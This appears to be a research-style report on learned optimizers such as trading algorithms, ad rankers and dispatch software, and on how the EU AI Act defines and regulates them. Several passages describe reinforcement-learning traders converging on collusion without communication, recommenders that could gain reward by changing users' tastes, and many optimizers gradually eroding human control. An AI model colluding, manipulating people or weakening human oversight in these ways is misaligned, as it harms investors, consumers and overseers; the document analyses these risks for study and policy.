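The forgetting rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. Although the programs never communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate, they end up with profits above the competitive level in one of two ways.

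When there is little random trading in the market and prices are slow to reflect information, the programs learn a punishment strategy. Each trades cautiously while the price stays near the level expected when they all do. A large deviation suggests that one of them is trading too much, and the programs then trade aggressively, which cuts everyone's profits. This makes it unprofitable for any program to stop trading cautiously first.

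In noisier markets, the programs reach a similar result through a learning error. Suppose a bold strategy earns 10 on average but swings between −30 and +50, while a cautious one always earns 6. If α is 0.5 and future profits are ignored, one bad round lowers a correct estimate of 10 for the bold strategy to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10. The program switches to the cautious strategy and may never try the bold one again, which would leave the error uncorrected. A lucky round raises the estimate to 30, but the program then keeps using the bold strategy, and later results correct the estimate. Over time, the programs therefore discard bold strategies too often. When all of them do this, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

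The example also shows that the outcome can depend on the settings. With α at 0.05, the same bad round would lower the estimate only to 8, and the program would stay with the bold strategy. Dou and colleagues find that in noisy markets a higher forgetting rate raises collusive profits. They also gave every program the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps produce collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They present the study as a proof of concept and do not estimate how much collusion exists in real markets.

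They argue that real firms might converge on similarly simple programs, because competing to build better algorithms would leave every firm with minimal profits. Jane Street and Hudson River Trading have committed billions of dollars to computing, which is hard to reconcile with this argument, although the money may go towards better forecasts rather than choosing orders. The Dutch regulator AFM found no firm in its 2022 sample using reinforcement learning to choose orders, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses the technique.

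In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the study itself rules out any agreement or intent. This is a serious objection for a prosecutor who has to prove an agreement, but it does not affect the simulation's other results, in which markets became less liquid, prices carried less information, and the extra profits came at the expense of other investors.

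### Field evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of retail pricing at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing. Stations that adopted it may also have differed from the others in ways that affect profits. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption by a company's headquarters to predict whether each of its stations adopted, since a headquarters decision is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

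Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, but only at stations with local competitors, according to a 2021 version by Assad and colleagues. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues looked at markets with exactly two stations. Margins did not change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. (The price at the pump would rise by much less, because the margin is only a small part of it.)

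This pattern suggests weaker competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if the software had only predicted demand better. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition". The researchers could not inspect the software. It might have learned to avoid price wars, or it might just have matched rivals' price cuts so quickly that cutting prices was no longer profitable. Motorists pay more either way, but the study does not confirm that the mechanisms in the trading simulation were the cause.

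More recent evidence on grocery prices is less conclusive. Fortune (2025) reported on an experiment by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organization, which found that Instacart offered nearly 75% of its grocery items at more than one price. Instacart, which uses AI-powered pricing tools, then announced that it would end the program behind some of these differences. The differences show that some customers paid more than others for the same item, but not that customers paid more overall.

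### Can an optimizer gain by changing people?

The AI safety researchers David Krueger and Micah Carroll have examined a less visible danger, that of systems changing what people want. A system that earns reward from people's behaviour can raise its score by serving their existing tastes better, or by changing those tastes so that their behaviour becomes easier to predict or more rewarding.

Suppose one feed suits a person's current interests and gets 10 clicks a day for 30 days, or 300 in total. Another gets 6 a day for the first 10 days, while the person develops a taste for a topic the platform has plenty of. It then gets 14 a day for the remaining 20 days, for a total of 340. A system that maximizes today's clicks chooses the first feed, but one that maximizes clicks over the month chooses the second, even if nobody at the company intended to change anyone's interests.

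The danger therefore depends heavily on how long a period the objective covers. The ad-ranking models described earlier mostly estimate a person's response to the next item, so slowly changing that person would do little to improve their results. But Milli and colleagues note that companies also choose between versions of a ranking system by testing which one keeps users coming back. A version that happens to change people's habits over several weeks could win such a test, even though none of its models selected items for that effect.

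The feed experiments support only part of this argument. On X, ranking changed whom people followed, and the change persisted, so a feed can alter its users' later behaviour. The change may have been a side effect of choosing engaging posts. In Piccardi's experiment, engagement did not change significantly when users saw more or fewer hostile posts, so there is no evidence there that making users more hostile would have benefited X. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical systems, one on immediate engagement and one on engagement over months, and measure whether the second changes its users more.

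### Many narrow systems at once

The safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch have argued that a great many optimizers, each harmless alone, could together erode human control if they took over decisions across an economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this erosion could end in an existential catastrophe through current trends and incentives alone, without any sudden advance in AI or any overtly hostile system.

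The argument might apply to the optimizers in this field as follows. A retailer lets software set its prices and plan its deliveries because the software does it better. Its competitors must do the same or lose business. Each company's managers could still overrule the software, but they do so less and less because overruling it costs money and fewer of them understand its decisions. Eventually, people have little practical influence on what happens, even though they still own the companies and hold the official positions.

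*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related route to harm, in which AI displaces so many workers that many people can no longer afford basic necessities. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and supports people.

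One can reply that narrow optimizers lack the abilities behind the extreme risks that rules for frontier models address, such as AI that helps to build weapons or escapes its developers' control. Those risks require a system that can plan in unfamiliar situations and carry skills from one task to another. GEM may have been trained with as much compute as some frontier models, but it was trained to learn how people respond to ads and posts. More compute makes it better at predicting those responses but doesn't enable it to write an exploit or copy itself to another server. Amazon's warehouse models forecast where robots will be a minute from now, which requires no other skill.

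This reply is a good reason not to treat an ad ranker like a frontier model. The distinction could become less clear as companies build language models into their ranking systems, as LinkedIn and Kuaishou already do, but so far those models only supply descriptions of members or ads. The reply is much weaker against the gradual argument, which doesn't require a system that plans, only many institutions that can't easily do without their software.

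But the gradual argument also depends on more than today's narrow systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Replacing most human workers would take systems far more general than a model that ranks ads or plans a courier's route. Narrow optimizers could be an early part of that process, but the evidence so far does not show that they could complete it alone.

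Meta changed how it delivers housing ads under a court-supervised settlement, at a cost to advertisers of about 12%, which shows that people can still correct at least one of these optimizers. That case was comparatively easy because it involved one company, one system and a measure both sides could agree on. When two petrol stations' programs stop competing, or several trading models amplify the same crash, no single company controls the outcome, and each may only lose business by correcting its own system.

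## Does the EU AI Act count them as AI systems?

Most of the EU AI Act applies only to "AI systems" as defined in Article 3(1), although general-purpose models have their own rules. A learned optimizer that does not meet the definition is outside most of the Act, whatever harm it does. Even a system that meets it may have no duties under the Act, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have none.

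The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. An AI system is:

1. a machine-based system,
2. designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy,
3. which may adapt after deployment,
4. which has explicit or implicit objectives,
5. which infers from its input how to generate outputs,
6. whose outputs are such things as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions,
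7. and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Villalobos-Quesada (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines. The word "may" makes adapting optional, "explicit or implicit" covers any objective, and the list of outputs is open-ended. An output only has to be capable of influencing something. Autonomy could exclude more, but neither the Act nor the Commission sets a minimum, and the Commission accepts a program as autonomous if it works out an answer from data someone types in. Tax software could arguably meet all of these requirements. The definition therefore relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from other programs.

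### What "infers" means

The Act explains inference in recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. Inference includes deriving models or algorithms from data, and it goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Under the recital, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons". According to the Commission, inferring how to generate outputs refers to building the system. A trading model whose weights never change after training can therefore still be an AI system.

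*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) emphasizes the word "how" in the Act's definition. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, may be extremely complicated, but people wrote the method it follows. Software that has learned from past cases how to decide asylum claims has inferred its method, so it is AI. By this test, a standard route solver resembles the compiler because it follows a procedure that people designed, even though it may search through millions of routes.

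Between a hand-written rule and a neural network there are many intermediate cases. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, grade them by how much the data determine:

| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole rule | Hard-coded rules, simple averages |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
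| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Regression that selects its own inputs |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods |
| 4 | The rule and the way it represents its inputs | Deep neural networks, transformers |

The Act does not specify at which level inference begins, and the dispute is mostly about level 1. Deep networks such as Meta's ad models are at the top of the scale, so they qualify wherever the threshold is.

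The grade does not measure how well a system works. Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from records of 150,000 borrowers. For one, an algorithm grouped the values of each input and chose which inputs to use. For the other, people did both by hand, and logistic regression only set the weights. The scorecards ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.8517 and 0.8502, but the automated one reached level 3 and the manual one only level 1. A lender could therefore replace an AI system with ordinary software and lose hardly any accuracy.

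They also argue for looking at the whole workflow, and grade a system by its highest-level component. A trading program in which a neural network forecasts the price and a hand-written rule sends the order is therefore at level 4. This approach is sensible, but it does not come from the Act.

### The list that the final Act dropped

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, defined AI as software that pursued human-defined objectives using any technique on an attached list. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021) reproduces the list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods, statistical approaches, and "search and optimization methods". Under that text, the solver in DoorDash's dispatch system would have counted as AI even without the learned models that supply its inputs.

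Glauner objected that the list classed almost all software as AI, since even a program that computes an average uses a statistical method. In a later compromise draft, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced the list with recitals that described machine learning and logic-based approaches and named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the final wording follows work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and names no technique in the article.

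Dropping the list made the definition less likely to go out of date when new techniques appear, but it also removed the only words that clearly covered optimization software. Such software now counts as AI only if it infers, and the Commission's attempt to explain what that means has caused much of the confusion.

### What the Commission includes and excludes

The guidelines clearly treat learned recommender systems as AI. In paragraph 37, the Commission mentions reinforcement learning that optimizes personalised content recommendations in search engines. Paragraph 57 describes AI-based recommenders that use large amounts of data and adapt to users' behaviour in real time, and contrasts them with systems that follow fixed rules. The Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically, which happens when an auction picks an ad.

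The definition excludes several kinds of software, including spreadsheets, sales dashboards and chess programs that search through moves using hand-written rules. Paragraphs 49 to 51 also exclude simple prediction, such as forecasting a share price from its historical average or tomorrow's temperature from last week's. The Commission's test is whether a basic statistical rule could match the system's performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

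Meta's engineers already measure ad models against such a baseline. They use normalized entropy, on which a model that scores 1 does no better than predicting the average click rate. The Commission does not say how far below 1 a model would have to score to count as an AI system. Villalobos-Quesada criticises the missing threshold, which could matter even more in trading. A forecast of the price one second ahead might be only slightly better than a naive guess and still be very profitable over millions of trades.

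The most important exclusion for learned optimizers, in paragraphs 42 to 45, covers systems that improve mathematical optimization or that speed up or approximate well-established optimization methods. The Commission specifically includes in this exclusion machine-learning models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". A heuristic is a shortcut for finding a good answer without checking every possibility.

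One of the Commission's examples is a weather forecasting system in which a conventional simulation calculates the physics of the atmosphere and a learned model replaces some of the slowest steps, such as those for clouds and turbulence. Another is a satellite network in which learned models predict traffic and help allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods. The Commission says only that such systems "may be excluded", because in its view learning makes the computation more efficient and does not change how the system makes decisions.

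### Problems with the optimization exclusion

Paragraph 42 fits badly with the rest of the guidelines. In paragraph 39, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that enable inference. Read literally, the two paragraphs could count a hand-designed solver as AI but exclude a learned model that helps it, which is roughly the reverse of what recital 12 suggests. The paragraphs are compatible if paragraph 39 covers only software that reasons from encoded knowledge, but the Commission does not say so.

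In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, republished by Conventus Law, the law firm Linklaters calls the exclusion odd because many AI tools just solve optimization problems. Training a model is optimization, whether the model is a regression with ten parameters or a network with billions. If the exclusion for "improving mathematical optimization" covered training, it would exclude nearly all of machine learning.

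The Commission also gives linear and logistic regression as examples of optimization methods. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to get a number z, and converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In a simple click model, z might be −4 for most people and −3 for those who have recently looked at shoes. The predicted chance of a click on a shoe ad is then 1.8% for most people and 4.7% for the recent shoppers. People chose this formula, but its weights were learned from data.

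The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is within the definition when it helps make decisions about people, such as who may receive public benefits. In that case the regression's weights determine the decision, so the regression is not speeding up some other decision process. Villalobos-Quesada reads paragraph 42 similarly, since its wording probably refers to tools that compute regressions faster and not to the regressions themselves. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, reads the same sentence as possibly exempting credit scoring and insurance underwriting, which commonly use regression.

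ICCL's reading is more convincing. It applies the Commission's own distinction between faster computation and a changed decision model. It also fits better with recital 12, under which a capacity to infer already goes beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 42 contradicts the recital by describing methods that can infer but do not go beyond such processing.

The Commission suggests that long and established use could be a sign of basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre" and says a method's age should be irrelevant. Data Protection Report gives a possible defence, that the Act is meant for new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. But age is a poor measure of how well people understand a method's risks. The same regression formula can use three facts about a customer or three million, and companies can apply it to new decisions at any time. Long use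 also doesn't show that anyone has looked for harm. Facebook had been selling ads for more than a decade before Ali and colleagues measured how unequally it delivered them.

Other critics think the definition is still too wide. Villalobos-Quesada examines a medical tool that estimates the chance of rheumatic disease from a patient's questionnaire answers. It uses logistic regression with inputs that researchers chose, and a person could do its arithmetic by hand. She could not establish whether it counts as an AI system. She warns that if very basic inference is enough, the Act may cover a wide range of simple statistical tools, and organisations may take on needless compliance work to be safe.

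Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, argue, conversely, that technically simple software can still have high-risk results, and that excluding it would let companies avoid the law by choosing a different design. They suggest basing the definition on how limited people's control over a system is, instead of how complex its technique is. That would bring the definition closer to the reason for regulating, though "limited controllability" would need a threshold too.

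Linklaters doubts that the uncertainty matters much in practice, because the uses that the Act regulates heavily will usually need software that is clearly AI. That is probably true of many of them, but credit scoring is an exception. The Act lists it as high-risk, and many lenders still do it with logistic regression, which is not clearly AI.

### Has anyone settled the question since?

The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on July 29, keeping the sentences that ICCL had criticised. The Commission intends the guidelines to "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025), but Villalobos-Quesada was still working from the July 2025 version in August 2026. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively,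 and until it does, a national regulator may read the definition differently.

EU legislators did not clarify the definition of "AI system" when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company sizes, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 3(1), which defines "AI system".

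In May 2026, Smith knew of only two cases at the Court of Justice that invoke the Act, both from Bulgaria (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026). Both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions. One is about automated phone bills (EUR-Lex, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The other, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists as pending, could touch on the definition. In that dispute between two insurers, a court expert used software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the Bulgarian court asks whether such software is a high-risk AI system. The Court of Justice could answer without deciding what "infers" means, since the high-risk category in question is for software that assists judicial authorities.

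### Ads, trades and delivery routes

An advertising ranker built on deep networks is very probably an AI system. It learns from data how to predict people's responses, it has an explicit objective, and its output determines which ads appear on a screen. Systems that retrain continuously, as GEM does, also adapt after deployment, although the definition does not require this.

A company could argue that the optimization exclusion applies because an ad auction is an optimization problem and the network merely estimates one number in it, the chance of a click. But no slower, exact formula exists for predicting clicks, so the network is not speeding up an established calculation, and the choice of ad depends on its prediction. The argument is somewhat stronger for the small early-stage models that reproduce the final stage's ranking, because they exist to save computation. Even so, they approximate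 another learned model and are only one part of the ranking system.

A learned trading model is very probably an AI system too, at least if it is a neural network or a similarly flexible model. Many firms in AFM's survey left the trading decision to hand-written code, but calling that code the whole system would do little to take a firm outside the definition. Article 3(1) names predictions among the outputs of an AI system, so the forecasting software can be an AI system even if the code that sends the order is not.

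The result is less certain for a firm that forecasts with linear regression. High-frequency firms have a reason to prefer such simple formulas because they run quickly. If ICCL is right about regression, the firm's forecasting system is probably an AI system. If paragraph 42 exempts regression in general, two firms could make the same trades and only one would be using an AI system under the Act.

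Trading also shows how a company could exploit the exclusion for human-defined rules, a danger that Meinel and colleagues raise for rule-based systems built on machine-learning results. Suppose a network finds that a price usually rises when buy orders outnumber sell orders by three to one. A programmer then writes that ratio into the trading code as a fixed rule, and the network never runs during trading. The word "solely" in recital 12 counts against an exemption, because a person did not define the rule alone. But a regulator who saw only the trading code would find an ordinary rule and need the firm's research records to learn where the rule came from.

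Whether a delivery-route optimizer counts as an AI system depends on what its learned part does. A courier with 15 stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion orders. An exact solver can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, and a learned heuristic can suggest which partial routes to try first. The case for the Commission's exclusion is clearest when the solver keeps going until it has proved that no route is shorter, because the heuristic then affects only how long that takes.

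Dispatch software may have to return a route before the solver can finish that proof. If the solver must stop after half a second and return the best route found so far, a better learned heuristic can change which route that is. The Commission's exclusion, as worded, still covers heuristics and approximations that maintain performance, but its reason for excluding them is much weaker here, so the status of such a heuristic is arguable. The network that Xu and colleagues trained to put a courier's stops in order is harder to exclude because it chooses the route itself, though a company could still describe it as a learned approximation of an established routing method.

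Amazon forecasts demand and then allocates trucks and staff, much as the satellite operator in the example forecasts traffic and then allocates bandwidth. If the satellite system is not AI, Amazon could argue that its planning software isn't either. But it would have to show that its models perform only about as well as established methods, which would be awkward because it adopted the models to do better.

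DoorDash would find the comparison harder to use, because its models predict how likely each courier is to accept an offer rather than speed up a known calculation. Data Protection Report also says that systems combining optimization with other techniques are unlikely to be exempt, because they are not simple. DoorDash's dispatch system as a whole is therefore probably an AI system, even though its solver does not learn.

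Software without any learned part can stay outside the definition even if it has the same effect as a learned optimizer. If the pricing programs at German petrol stations only follow a price-matching rule that a programmer wrote, they are probably not AI systems, even though motorists still pay the higher margin.

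## Which duties under the EU AI Act apply to them?

Companies usually have few duties under the Act for a learned optimizer that counts as an AI system, because most AI systems "pose limited to no risk", according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Whatever the risk, Article 4 requires every company that provides or uses an AI system to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the company need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

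The heavier duties depend on what a system does and what it is for. The Act bans a few practices, places its main duties on high-risk systems, and requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated media, among other things. These rules also apply to systems a company builds for its own use, so a trading firm cannot avoid them by keeping its model in-house.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), is about product safety. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product.

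Under the second route, in Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is for one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure, essential services and elections. The list is exhaustive, so software that works in one of these areas but has some other use is not high-risk by this route.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must then manage its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and monitor the system in use.

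Whether a system has a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. The provider's instructions and advertising count as evidence of that purpose. The provider must classify the system before putting it into service, so the classification doesn't depend on what the system later turns out to do. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the intended purpose, although it can affect whether an exemption applies.

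### The exemptions, and why profiling defeats them

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that has a listed use if the system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
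- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, reliability or likely behaviour. An ad ranker that predicts whether a particular person will click is clearly profiling that person. But profiling only removes the exemptions from a system that already has a listed use, so a ranker can profile hundreds of millions of people to sell shoes without becoming high-risk.

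A company also can't avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A company therefore could not claim that the early stages of an ad-ranking system are merely preparatory when they determine which ads reach the final stage.

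### Which uses are on the list?

The Commission published the draft for consultation on May 19, 2026. The consultation ran until July 23, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that even the final guidelines will not be binding.

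The table sorts the uses that matter most for learned optimizers. The entries on product and housing ads, general feeds and proprietary trading (trading with a firm's own money) apply the Annex III list directly, and the others follow the draft.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who sees an ad for a job vacancy, based on their data | Yes | Recruitment, point 4(a) |
| Choosing who sees an ad for a product or a home | No | Not listed |
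| Giving couriers work according to their acceptance rates or ratings | Yes | Managing workers, point 4(b) |
| Assigning deliveries by distance, or planning routes | Generally no | Neutral criteria |
| Scoring a person's credit for a mortgage | Yes | Essential services, point 5(b) |
| Deciding whether to lend a client money to trade securities | No | Not an essential service |
| Proprietary trading | No | Not listed |
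| Adjusting traffic lights to live traffic | Yes, if a designated critical entity uses it | Critical infrastructure, point 2 |
| Choosing who sees a political ad | Yes | Elections, point 8(b) |
| Ranking a general social media feed | No, unless meant to influence votes | Intended purpose |

Proprietary trading is the clearest omission. None of the listed high-risk uses resembles it, and ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, has said that AI trading is not one. The high-risk duties therefore don't apply to a forecasting model that helps amplify a crash, however much money it moves.

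Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that estimates whether a person will repay a mortgage or consumer loan is high-risk. A system that only sets the price of the loan is not, unless the two functions form one integrated process. Systems that score only companies, or whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, are also not high-risk. The same is true of a system that chooses which customers receive a bank's marketing offer, provided that this choice plays no part in assessing their credit.

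### Job ads, but not housing ads

The draft includes an example that closely resembles Facebook's job advertising. A system on a social network collects data on users' browsing and characteristics, takes an advertiser's criteria, and decides which people to prioritise. The Commission considers this high-risk because it affects who learns about a vacancy.

Ali and colleagues found large skews even when advertisers set identical targeting, so it matters whether "targeted" refers to the advertiser's choices or the platform's. The draft refers to ads "algorithmically tailored to reach certain groups", which suggests that the platform's choices count. It also treats a system as high-risk if the system uses profiling to place job ads or could lead to discrimination in access to work.

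The draft leaves out ads placed solely to match a website's content, such as a nursing vacancy on a nursing site that anyone can visit. It also leaves out general ads that present a company as a good employer without offering a particular job, even if software optimises who sees them. An employer could use such ads to reach mostly men and then recruit from those who respond, though a regulator could reasonably look at the whole campaign.

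The same ranker may handle both job ads and shoe ads. For credit scoring, the Commission's draft treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it for both essential and non-essential services. By the same reasoning, a platform's whole ad-ranking system would be high-risk if the platform offers it for job ads. The platform could avoid this by refusing job ads or building a separate system for them.

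The duties for job ads fit the harm fairly well. The provider has to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which is roughly what the US settlement required of Meta for housing ads. But the EU's list does not include housing ads. It also leaves out college ads, because showing someone an ad does not decide whether a college admits them.

The EU has at least made it easier for providers to correct bias voluntarily. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added an article to the AI Act that lets providers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The article expressly creates no obligation to do so.

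### Couriers, warehouses and traffic

A dispatch system is high-risk if it allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. The draft's example is software that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline offers or respond slowly. But assigning an order to the nearest available courier relies on objective facts about the job.

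DoorDash estimates whether a courier will accept an offer. A European platform that based such an estimate on distance, pay and time of day could argue that it was using neutral criteria. If it used each courier's past refusals, it would be allocating work by individual behaviour. Both versions might produce nearly the same routes, and an outsider could not tell them apart without seeing the model's inputs.

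Software that sets couriers' pay from their ratings is also high-risk. The high-risk list doesn't cover software that sets customer prices without affecting pay, so the pricing programs at German petrol stations and on Instacart would fall outside it.

Optimizers of physical systems are high-risk mainly when they are safety components. The European Union clarified this term in 2026. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if companies use it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, without any safety role. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

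Suppose planning software directs robots around a warehouse, and separate sensors stop any robot that gets too close to a worker. If the planner fails, it causes a traffic jam but no injuries, so it is not a safety component. If the planner alone keeps robots away from people, its failure could injure someone, so it is a safety component even if the company bought it only for speed.

Even then, the Act's main duties might not apply directly, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

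The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III is narrow as well. It covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not parcel networks or stock exchanges. The Commission would also limit the entry to systems for operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

The draft excludes a platform that only analyses traffic flow but includes software that adjusts traffic lights. Under the draft, an infrastructure system would count only if it has one of several protective functions, such as detecting danger or limiting damage. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), which became law two months later and also covers systems that are dangerous when they fail. The final guidelines will need to resolve the difference.

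### Influencing elections without meaning to

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The draft applies it to systems that optimise the delivery of political ads, including specialised recommender systems. Point 8(b) does not cover tools that only help run a campaign, such as software for scheduling rallies.

The Commission treats a system's actual effect as irrelevant to whether it is high-risk. A chatbot that a party builds to win votes is high-risk even if it persuades nobody. A general feed ranker is not high-risk if its provider intends it only to hold users' attention, even if it also changes their political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction. If a company learned of such an effect and kept the ranker because of it, a regulator could argue that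 the intended purpose had changed, but would probably need internal documents to prove it.

### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives companies more time but does not materially reduce the work of complying.

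Some systems may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that further units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

This rule suits a product that is finished when it leaves the factory better than a ranker that trains continuously. Training on yesterday's clicks changes the model's weights but arguably not its design, whereas a new architecture probably changes the design. A platform could therefore keep an old job-ad ranker outside the rules for years by updating only its weights. A company like Meta, which has gained conversions by repeatedly redesigning its models, would give up further gains of that kind, but a smaller platform might accept the loss.

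### Does an advertising optimizer break the ban on manipulation?

The bans on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) and on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) have applied since February 2025, and they cover AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. They are therefore the strictest rules in the Act that could already apply to ordinary product ads.

Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets several conditions together. It must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

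A ranker that shows a shoe ad to someone who has been looking at shoes does not meet the first condition, because predicting an interest is not deceptive and the person can see the ad. A system that tests thousands of versions of an ad is a harder case. It might learn that a false countdown timer makes hurried shoppers buy, and that timer would be deceptive whether a person or a model chose it.

A system might instead show people nothing false, but learn to send each person an ad at the hour when they are least likely to resist it. This technique is less clearly "purposefully" manipulative, because the company asked only for more purchases. A regulator could reply that the company chose the objective, saw what the system was doing and kept it running. The article also covers practices that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

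The distortion must impair a person's decision, not just influence it. Meta's gains in conversions mean that some people took actions they would not have taken under the older systems, but some of them may simply have seen a more useful ad. To prove impairment, a regulator would have to show that the technique interfered with people's judgement, which it could not do with conversion figures alone.

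Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. Recital 29 describes it as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and recognizes that harm can build up over time. A series of ads that leads someone into ruinous debt could qualify, but an unwanted pair of shoes normally would not. The feed experiments found more anger and small changes in feeling towards the other party, which would be hard to present as significant harm to any one user.

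Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. It might cover a ranker that learns to show expensive short-term loans to people in severe financial difficulty because they respond most often. The model could do this without a variable labelled "poverty", since browsing and spending records can reveal financial difficulty. The company might argue that it only found willing customers, and a regulator would have to show that the ads distorted their choices.

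Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, including in advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. Whether an optimizer qualifies depends partly on whether it complies with consumer and data protection law. Breaking those laws would not automatically violate Article 5, because the regulator would still have to prove distortion and significant harm. An ordinary ad ranker therefore probably complies with Article 5, though particular campaigns it runs might not.

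### What the AI Office can now demand

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act. Under the 2026 regulation, it is now the only authority that supervises providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These systems include the rankers inside Facebook and Instagram. National authorities still supervise most trading firms and delivery companies.

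These powers do not add a duty to make a ranker safer or fairer. Article 75(1) makes the Office responsible for enforcing "the obligations under this Regulation", which are the same as before. A product-ad ranker that was not high-risk before the amendment does not become high-risk because it comes under the Office's supervision.

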